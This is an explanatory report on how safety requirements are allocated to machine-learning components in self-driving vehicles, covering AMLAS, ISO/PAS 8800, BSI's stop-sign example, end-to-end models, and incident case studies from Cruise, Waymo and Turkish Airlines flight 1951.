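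AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers how ML components receive their safety requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's current form, which has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds a part to the component's safety case.

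### The scoping stage of AMLAS

Scoping starts from four documents. The last column shows what they might contain for the driverless taxi.

| Input | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System safety requirements | What the vehicle must do to control the hazards that analysts have found | The taxi stops for pedestrians at crossings |
| Operating environment | The conditions in which the vehicle drives | City streets, dry weather or light rain, up to 60 km/h |
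| System description | The architecture, including sensors and other components | The camera feeds the detector, and the detector feeds the tracker |
| Component description | The component's role and interfaces | The detector receives an image and returns labelled boxes |

Engineers use these documents to decide which safety requirements the component must meet. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning and would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the original version of the method, adds that redundancy from conventional components can reduce what the ML component has to achieve. A human who checks the component's output can also reduce this, but the team then has to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

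The team then fills in a template for the scoping argument, whose top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment. Two parts support this claim, one about developing the component and one about deploying it. The argument also includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements correctly.

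Scoping can be among the hardest parts of the work. Paterson and colleagues describe a project that applied AMLAS to the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's output could lead to them.

### From a pedestrian to a bounding box

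The 2021 guidance traces one requirement from the vehicle to the model. A subsystem must identify pedestrians at a crossing. For the object detector, this means it must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, it means that no bounding box (the rectangle a detector draws around an object) may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

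The first translation replaces a purpose, stopping in time, with a distance. Fifty metres is plenty for the taxi with a 650-millisecond reaction time, which needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. From 100 kilometres an hour it would need about 66 metres, so the same requirement becomes inadequate if the company extends the service to faster roads. Read literally, the requirement also doesn't cover a pedestrian who reaches the crossing when the car is 30 metres away.

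The second translation loses more. The rule applies only to boxes the model produces, so a model that misses a pedestrian altogether does not break it. It sets no minimum size, so a box around the head alone would pass. It also omits the 50 metres and the time available.

Hawkins and colleagues then refine the rule into several requirements. The model must place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work in the expected lighting and regardless of a person's pose. These requirements address some of the gaps in the rule, but both numbers should be treated with care.

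The detector in the braking example estimated distance from how high the pedestrian's feet appeared in the image. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways error of 5 pixels amounts to 25 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, but a vertical error of 5 pixels can change the estimated distance to anywhere between 42 and 61 metres. Accuracy usually means the share of all images that the model classifies correctly. If 95 per cent of the test images contain nobody, a model that never reports a person scores 0.95 and passes.

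The guidance describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements they can write for a model, and it requires a justification for the translation. To provide one, experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a component that only just meets them and see whether the vehicle is still safe. Requirements with time limits go back to the system safety process where necessary, because a model can't be tested for speed without the hardware that will run it. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

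### What AMLAS takes as given

AMLAS assumes that the allocation is correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the overall system. This is reasonable, because a method for one component has to take some things as given, and writing the assumption down lets a reviewer ask who has checked it.

But the assumption is recorded only for components to which the team applies AMLAS. Suppose the taxi's hazard analysis assigns a requirement to the detector but none to the weather feed, which uses an ML model to predict rain. The detector's scoping argument will include the assumption. The weather feed will have no scoping argument, so a reviewer will have nowhere to question the missing requirement. Applying AMLAS carefully to the other components will not correct this omission.

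The method does include feedback, in which engineers analyse the model's outputs for new ways it can fail and report these to the system safety process. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, where deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. This finding led the team to re-evaluate its hazard analysis. Such feedback depends on somebody already examining the component, so it is little help with the weather feed.

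A team can check for this by comparing the list of safety-related components with the list of allocated requirements. Tracing data dependencies marked 12 of the taxi's 14 components as safety-related, or 13 counting the shared processor. Each of them should have either an allocated requirement or a written reason for having none.

### Item, AI system, AI component and AI model

ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document on AI safety, also starts from requirements that somebody else has allocated. It divides the vehicle into levels, and the level determines which standard applies. The table combines the levels that Skoglund and colleagues describe with definitions that Nolte and colleagues quote.

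| Level | Meaning | Example | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The function at vehicle level | Obeying traffic signs | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | An item or element that uses one or more AI models | Sign detection | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component that is not a model | Processing before or after the model | Resizing the image | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | A construct that draws inferences from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge" | The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

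An AI model is also an AI component, so an AI system can contain parts under both standards. The definition of an AI model covers more than machine learning. Nolte and colleagues point out that it includes older expert systems that reason over a knowledge base, but not programs that only follow predefined rules.

ISO 26262 still applies to some faults inside the AI system. For example, it covers random hardware faults, such as a damaged memory chip changing one of the network's weights. If the network is undamaged but mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign, ISO/PAS 8800 applies. Teams also need ISO 21448 for functions that depend on complex sensors such as cameras.

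Safety requirements must cover the kind of image that pre-processing passes to the model, because a change to pre-processing can worsen the model's performance even when neither part has a defect. For example, an engineer might improve the resizing software so that it produces sharper images, and test it fully under ISO 26262. The network may then perform worse because it was trained on softer images.

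If the AI system cannot fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the *encompassing system*, the larger system that contains it. That team might restrict where the car drives, add a different sensor or change the allocation of requirements.

### BSI's stop-sign example

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example of this process, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies PD ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that detects traffic signs, which is much the same example as in the journal version of AMLAS.

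The AI system in the example prepares the camera image, draws boxes around objects and labels what is in them. The preparation step may reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera, and the encompassing system can then bring the car to a safe state. The results go to an object database outside the AI system. This database has limited capacity, so it has to merge and discard objects. Discarding a correctly detected stop sign would be as dangerous as missing it, so the database needs a safety requirement too.

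Before allocating requirements, the team defines the inputs in two ways. One definition describes the environment, such as roads and weather, and the other describes the data, such as image size and resolution. The vehicle analysis then sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs the car will meet, the frame rate and the braking distance, engineers derive three requirements for the ML component:

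- It correctly detects stop signs on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It falsely detects a stop sign in less than 1 per cent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement follows the wording of Paterson and colleagues. In the BSI version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. The intended meaning is presumably the same, but a supplier could read the BSI version as allowing false detections in 98 frames out of 100.

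Even when an ML component's requirement is clear, other components have to handle its remaining errors. At ten frames a second, a component with a 1 per cent error rate falsely detects a stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software therefore has to wait for several detections before it brakes, so its rule for doing this is safety-related.

Meeting the first requirement does not ensure that the car meets the limit from which the requirement was derived, because a share of frames does not distinguish scattered misses from repeated misses of the same signs. If the car passes 400 stop signs per 1,000 miles and the detector never recognises the 5 per cent that are faded, the car misses 20 signs per 1,000 miles, but the detector can still meet the requirement.

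The next step combines all three requirements into one, that the model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score rises when the model finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms or draws more accurate boxes, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. The score also doesn't reflect the consequences of errors. Hawkins and colleagues note in the AMLAS guidance that reading a 40 sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, but a standard precision score counts both errors equally.

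The score is least suited to the position requirement, because it measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one, not a distance in metres. If a box is 5 per cent too wide and 5 per cent too tall, the score is still about 91 per cent, which is very good. But if the car judges distance by the sign's apparent size, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at 76 metres, an error about three times the permitted 1.2 metres. To meet the requirement, the car probably needs another source of distance, such as lidar or a map, and that source needs an allocated requirement as well.

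Both publications ask for evidence that the threshold is good enough, but they reverse the implication that needs to be shown. They ask engineers to show that an overlap that violates the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement, which would show that the precision requirement is not stricter than necessary. A safety case needs to show that every model that meets the precision requirement also meets the distance requirement.

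### Data requirements and fog

In the BSI example, the training data have their own requirements. The images must be representative of those from the car's camera and show signs found on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if something partly hides it. The data must include the same number of samples of each sign, and samples for every workable combination of conditions such as rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

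The team in the example uses about 52,000 images from German roads and removes the signs that do not apply in Britain. This satisfies the wording of the requirement about British signs, but the example does not mention adding British signs that are missing from the German images. To balance the data, the team merges the rare warnings about different kinds of wildlife into one class. The car can then no longer distinguish them, and somebody has to decide whether that matters for how it drives.

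The developers also start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which saves training time. The car's item scope should therefore list that network and, as far as it can be traced, its training data.

In verification, the chosen model keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Someone still has to establish how thick real fog is at that level. Hawkins suggests that if the model falls short, the team could renegotiate its requirements so that the car only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a way to measure fog, so relaxing the detector's requirement would add another data source to the item, just as excluding snow from the operational design domain does.

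### Deriving the numbers from a crash rate

The BSI example describes the factors that lead to the 95 per cent but does not show the calculation. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a general way to connect a crash rate to the performance of a perception component. They look for *hazardous misperception patterns*, which combine a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one type of error sequence, the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames.

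For each pattern, the crash rate is the product of three factors:

crash rate = frequency of the situation × probability of the errors in that situation × probability that they end in a crash.

Suppose the taxi approaches an occupied crossing once every 10 kilometres, and half of the dangerous error sequences end in a crash. If the company accepts one such crash in 10 million kilometres, such a sequence may occur in at most one of every 500,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues then break this limit down by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain, until engineers can test each part.

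A requirement based on patterns of missed detections preserves more of the safety requirement than one based on a share of frames, because it distinguishes a long gap in detection from scattered misses. It also takes much more work, since analysts have to find all the patterns. They start by assuming that every other component operates as designed. They can relax this assumption, for example by including a failure rate for the camera, but only for components they have thought of.

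Aviation has a similar gap. Aircraft engineers routinely divide numerical safety objectives among the parts of an aircraft, but in conventional systems they assign them only to hardware. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), current guidance does not explain how to turn such an objective into valid performance requirements for a machine-learned component. The paper offers an initial method.

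### When one network does the driving

All these methods need a component with its own function. An *end-to-end* driving model turns sensor input into a planned path or steering commands within one network, so it has no separate detector that could receive a requirement about pedestrians. Developers like this design because they can train everything for the driving task itself. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) summarises the argument that it avoids errors that build up through separately trained modules and is easier to scale.

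In 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* explained that an end-to-end system has no distinct units in the usual sense. Researchers may find parts of a trained network that seem to detect lanes or people, but retraining with slightly different data can rearrange them. A requirement written for one of these parts might therefore no longer apply to anything after the next update. The paper recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

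Companies adopted them anyway, and the scope has to move outwards to the whole model, its data and its surroundings.

| | Separate components | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement about pedestrians | The detector finds them and the planner brakes | The car stops before an occupied crossing |
| Training data | People labelled pedestrians correctly | Recorded drivers behaved safely near pedestrians |
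| After retraining the model | Engineers retest the detector and its effect on the car | Engineers retest all driving behaviour |
| After a failure | The object list shows whether the car detected the person | The cause may remain unclear |

One advantage of the whole-model approach is that the requirement needs less translation. Ghalan and colleagues start from the requirement that a car stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. For a speed of 32 kilometres an hour, they convert this margin into a maximum lasting steering error of about 0.84 degrees. This limit applies directly to the network's output, without an intermediate requirement on bounding boxes.

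They then calculated how far the steering of four small networks could drift in fog, at night and in low sun. For each position on a simulated road, they blended a clear image with a degraded one and computed bounds on the steering for every strength of the blend. This let them find conditions in which networks trained only on clear images failed, without driving in those conditions. The calculation also showed that testing a few conditions is not enough, because a network can be within the limit at the tested strengths and have its worst case between them.

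This evidence is promising, but the task was narrow, since the networks only steered, at constant speed, on two simulated roads. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also differ from thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a mathematical model of fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but their network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. The BSI example may have the same problem, because it uses simple mathematical models to add fog to its training images.

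### Safety cases for end-to-end models

Hazard analysis can also start from the model's external behaviour. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa et al., 2026) analyses SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and spoken-style instructions and produces driving actions and explanations. The paper combines five functions of the model, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. The resulting safety case argues that the model rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones.

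The five functions describe the model as a whole, so they still apply after retraining. But the nine situations are mostly manoeuvres. "Vehicle slowing down" covers both an empty road and a child running after a ball, so a team would have to divide it much further before testing could support a claim about it. The case study also takes place entirely in a simulator.

Researchers from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving, take a different approach in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). They apply a safety case framework to Wayve's AV2.0 system and divide the argument by phase of development: requirements, testing, and operation after release. Within each phase, they examine the people, tools, methods, materials (including datasets), organisation and measurements involved.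 The full argument may have more than 150 parts, none of which depends on knowing what happens inside the network.

This covers many things that a diagram of the car would omit, and UL 4600's broad definition of the item calls for the same breadth. But most of the published examples are evidence about the process. For example, the framework uses testers' CVs and a report checking their qualifications to show that the right people test the system. A well-qualified test manager makes good tests more likely, but the safety case also needs test results, and the paper reports none for AV2.0.

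Unlike AMLAS, which leaves the completeness of requirements to another document, the framework addresses it in the safety argument itself. Its top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, becomes the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and a side claim must justify that these requirements are complete and correct. Even with a category for every activity, some hazards may still have no requirement.

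Robotaxi operator Waymo argues against relying on a single network. Waymo (2026) warns that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures" and describes a separate onboard system that checks every path its driving software proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a company representative says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach. Waymo competes with them and published no figures with the claim, so the claim is better evidence of Waymo's position than of how safe these designs are.

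Waymo's own design is a compromise. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers train the model end to end but also have it output objects and road features, which other software can check while the car is driving. Engineers can again set requirements for these outputs, but the outputs only partly restore the old boundaries between components, because the parts of the model also exchange learned internal data that no person can read directly. The object list might include a pedestrian whom the planning part ignores, so the path needs its own requirement in addition to the one for the list.

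There is little evidence from outside the companies to settle the dispute. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the public evidence is mainly benchmark results, not safety guarantees that would support deployment. It predicts that practical systems will need limits or monitors while they drive. Waymo's checking system is also based on AI, so it needs its own allocated requirements and training data, and it belongs in the item scope alongside the model it checks.

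## What have incidents shown about parts that were left out?

Accident investigations and recall filings provide evidence of how data suppliers have affected real vehicles. Four cases are well documented: a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, a Waymo robotaxi that hit a utility pole in 2024, Waymo cars that blocked streets in San Francisco in 2025, and a Turkish Airlines jet that crashed in 2009. Waymo cases from 2026 involve road closures, floods and a school bus. The documents record what a component did, but only sometimes how people regarded it beforehand.

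### Cruise: a frontal collision mistaken for a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The driverless car ran her over and stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis in a filing to a California regulator.

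| Time relative to the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian while the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
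| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel-speed data trigger another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The collision detection software selected the car's response partly by where the impact had occurred. It inferred the location from the object track, which recorded where the pedestrian had been just before the impact. At that moment the lidar sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore treated the collision as a side impact and selected pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

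A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was meant to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and the car drove on. With the correct label, the car might have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

The pull-over depended on the pedestrian's position. The detector's trouble in classifying her made no difference, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. Engineers would therefore have missed the error if they had required only that pedestrians be labelled correctly, or if they had set a requirement for position but tested it only on people in full view.

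The wheel-speed sensors, another source of data, limited the harm. The pedestrian's body held back one of the wheels, and the car stopped because its wheel-speed readings didn't match. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before moving.

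Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman therefore cites the case as a reason to analyse functional insufficiencies as well as failures and faults.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving software and names the "Collision Detection Subsystem" as the defective equipment. Cruise updated that subsystem and said that the car would have stayed still with the update. The report does not mention the object track or the map, the two components that supplied data for the subsystem's decision.

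Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. Its cars had driven a little over 8 million kilometres. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5 to 39 per cent, so test driving would probably not have revealed the problem.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in the first place. Exponent concluded that this might have been impossible even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But it calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. The planning software checked only for conflicts with the car's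 own path, so it did not use this warning. Tracing existing data flows would not reveal such a gap, because the relevant flow was missing.

Exponent did not review Cruise's wider safety systems, so its analysis doesn't show how the company had classified the map or the object track. Koopman reports that staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through an impact like this one.

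Tracking errors can also cause simpler crashes. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back half of a long articulated bus it was following. The car had detected both halves, but it disregarded the back half while tracking the front.

### Waymo: a utility pole and a missing road edge

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

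- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much damage hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The car detected the pole but treated hitting it as acceptable. A test that checked only whether objects were detected would have counted this as a success.

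The map and the damage score each protected against an error in the other, but their errors may not have been independent. Poles are unusual within the paved surface, so the people who draw maps and the people who collect training images could both easily overlook them.

Waymo already had specifications for its map. The recall report describes the mapping work as making sure that the map meets those specifications near poles, which suggests that in some places it had not met them. Waymo did not say what caused the defect.

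Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash and started updating the driving software on 29 May. By 6 June, every affected vehicle had the new software and map. Unlike Cruise, Waymo listed the map as a separate recalled component, and it defined the recalled product by a software date and a map date. A safety case for such a car should likewise state which map it covers, because the same software may be safe with one map and not with another.

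### Closed freeways and flooded lanes

Two years later, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times in April 2026. The road works there were planned, so the closures were known before the cars set off. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

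Waymo attributed the defect to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay with perception and how much with planning. The remedy addressed both, and Waymo also introduced better ways to identify planned closures and gave remote assistance a larger role when a car enters a construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

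*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and by 30 November 2026 it still had no fix that would let them return to freeways.

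Floods led to another recall in 2026, but this time the fault was in how the car responded to correct data. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Keeping the cars away from floods then depended on weather data and maps, as in the earlier snow example. A component that played no part in a defect can therefore become safety-related if the remedy relies on it.

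### San Francisco: answers that came too late

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped before the crossing, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. The outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog that delayed answers, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

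Remote assistance is a data supplier in this chain. It doesn't steer the car, but a car that sends a request may wait for the answer, and the wait depends on how many other cars are also sending requests. That wait can grow quickly as the fleet grows. Suppose 50 remote operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 100 a minute, and each car drives for six minutes between requests.

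| Cars in the area without power | Average time until a car has its answer |
|---|---|
| 400 | About 30 seconds |
| 800 | 2 minutes |
| 1,600 | 10 minutes |

With 800 cars, the operators need eight minutes to answer one request from each. The cars drive for six of those minutes and stand still for the other two. Doubling the fleet makes the wait five times as long, although no component has changed. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits Waymo's explanation. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, found that they worked in smaller outages, and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

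Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively. This makes the cars less dependent on one data supplier but adds another. If the data wrongly report an outage, a car might treat a faulty light as part of it and cross too confidently, so the outage data also belong in the item scope.

Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention a loss of mobile service, but lost communications have stranded robotaxis before. In a 2024 paper, Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network, even though the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. They also ask what would happen if a disaster cut communications or the power to traffic lights.

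Stranded cars can also block one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance deals with each car separately, because an operator might correctly tell a car to proceed without knowing that another robotaxi is blocking it.

The consequences also affect people who never ride in a robotaxi. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen note that none definitively harmed anyone, but each could delay help or distract responders from the emergency.

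### Austin: an answer that was wrong

Remote assistance can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance a query on whether this was a school bus with active signals. An operator in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

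These findings are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers at the scene did no better than the operator.

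Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's signals were still on. All affected vehicles had received the update by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December. In January, the car in Austin also set off too early, but because of the answer it received. A hazard analysis that covered only the onboard software would have missed this second cause.

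Operators answered late in San Francisco and gave a plausible but wrong answer in Austin. A deadline can protect against late answers. For example, the car could pull over if no answer arrives within 20 seconds. A wrong answer is harder to catch. In Austin, the car could have kept waiting because its cameras could still detect the stop arms, but asking operators is of little use if the car overrules them whenever their answer conflicts with its own assessment. For school buses, it might be reasonable to let an operator order a stop but not cancel one while the car still detects the signals.

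### Turkish Airlines flight 1951: a precedent without machine learning

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board published its investigation as *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

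The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The right one fed the autopilot flying the approach, and the left one fed the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The left altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 feet.

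The autopilot had the correct height and kept raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway, so the aircraft slowed down. *Automation at odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) traces the stall to this divergence between the autopilot and the autothrottle. A stall warning sounded at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain took over at that moment, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back. By the time the pilots had selected full thrust, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

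A second altimeter did not help, because the autothrottle would switch to it only if the left one detected its own error, which it did not. The disagreement between the altimeters did trigger an amber warning light when the pilots set the speed brakes for landing, but the light concerned only the speed brakes and gave no information about the engines.

The manuals did not explain the connection between the left altimeter and the autothrottle. With the right autopilot engaged, pilots could reasonably assume that a fault on the left side had no effect on the approach. They saw several symptoms of the same fault, including false landing gear warnings and an autopilot that would not engage, but had no documentation linking these symptoms to the engines. The connection was carried over from the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's side.

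This is the only one of the four cases in which documents record clearly how people had regarded the part:

- Turkish Airlines had raised altimeter problems with Boeing since 2001 and looked for technical solutions, such as protection against corrosion. Its pilots sent 550 flight safety reports in 2008, none of which mentioned these problems.
- Crews had experienced two similar incidents shortly before the accident. They did not report them, because the fault didn't recur on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.
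- In 2004, Boeing's safety review board discussed two incidents in which the autothrottle had gone into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene.

Boeing's reasoning resembles a controllability rating under ISO 26262, in which a capable driver lowers the risk. It had some basis, because the warnings worked and the Dutch Safety Board found that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had followed the recovery procedure immediately. The crew should also have broken off the landing at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished preparing for it. But Boeing relied on pilots to notice the effects of a connection that nobody had explained to them. The crew were also busy, and an unusually late descent towards the runway made idle engines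 seem normal at first.

The small number of reports also made the problem easy to underestimate. Boeing received about 13,000 technical reports a year on this generation of the 737, and very few concerned altimeter errors that affected the automatic flight system. Flight data from several airlines later showed that such errors had occurred several times as often as pilots had reported them.

A week after the crash, Boeing told all airlines that flew the 737 the known facts. The Dutch Safety Board recommended a more reliable altimeter and an autothrottle that does not respond dangerously to a wrong height. It also called for an assessment of an audible low-speed warning and for regular training in stall recovery. Boeing objected to a checklist for pilots because the altimeter had signalled no fault that could prompt them to use it. That objection is sound, and it also applies to a neural network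 that reports a wrong distance with high confidence.

### How far the evidence goes

The cases show that a component that supplies data can determine the outcome even when the component that uses the data works as designed. Cruise's software followed its rule for a side impact, and the autothrottle on Flight 1951 followed its rule for a landing. Flight 1951 also shows that the problem can occur without machine learning.

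The incidents are much weaker evidence that anyone had left these parts out of scope. In three of the four cases, people had clearly given the part some attention but relied on a false assumption.

| Case | What people had done beforehand | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Unclear for the object track and the map | The track is accurate at the moment of impact |
| Utility pole | Waymo had specifications for the map | The map meets them near poles |
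| Power outage | Waymo had added remote confirmation as a precaution | Operators can keep up with the requests |
| Flight 1951 | Boeing had reviewed the altimeter's effect on the autothrottle | Pilots will notice the loss of speed and react in time |

Listing "map" or "remote assistance" would have changed little unless the entry also stated the assumption in a form that somebody could check, such as "operators answer within 30 seconds when 800 cars lose their traffic lights at once".

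These cases also cannot be used to estimate how common such omissions are. They were chosen because a data supplier played a part, and the flood recall shows that the fault can lie elsewhere. Recall filings cover only defects that a company or regulator has noticed, and there is no matching record of data suppliers that a team left out without consequences. The cases do not measure overall safety either. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if every defect described here were real.

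It is also uncertain whether a better scope would have prevented the harm. In the freeway recalls, Waymo had identified planned closures as part of the problem by June 2026, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Boeing knew in 2004 that a wrong height reading could idle the engines, and judged the risk acceptable. The power outage is the best case for prevention, because Waymo could have simulated a whole district of dark traffic lights and counted the unanswered requests before any car stood in a crossing.

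## How can anyone tell that the scope is complete, and that it stays so?

Tracing is only as complete as the arrows people have drawn and the hazards they have listed. If nobody lists a door opening as a hazard, for example, even a perfect search will leave out the cabin display.

The National Academies write that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system". Nobody can have that knowledge for an ML component on a public road. The road is an *open world*, in which a vehicle meets new kinds of objects even inside its ODD. The training data define what the component should do, and nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and lidar scan, so the component's specification also has gaps.

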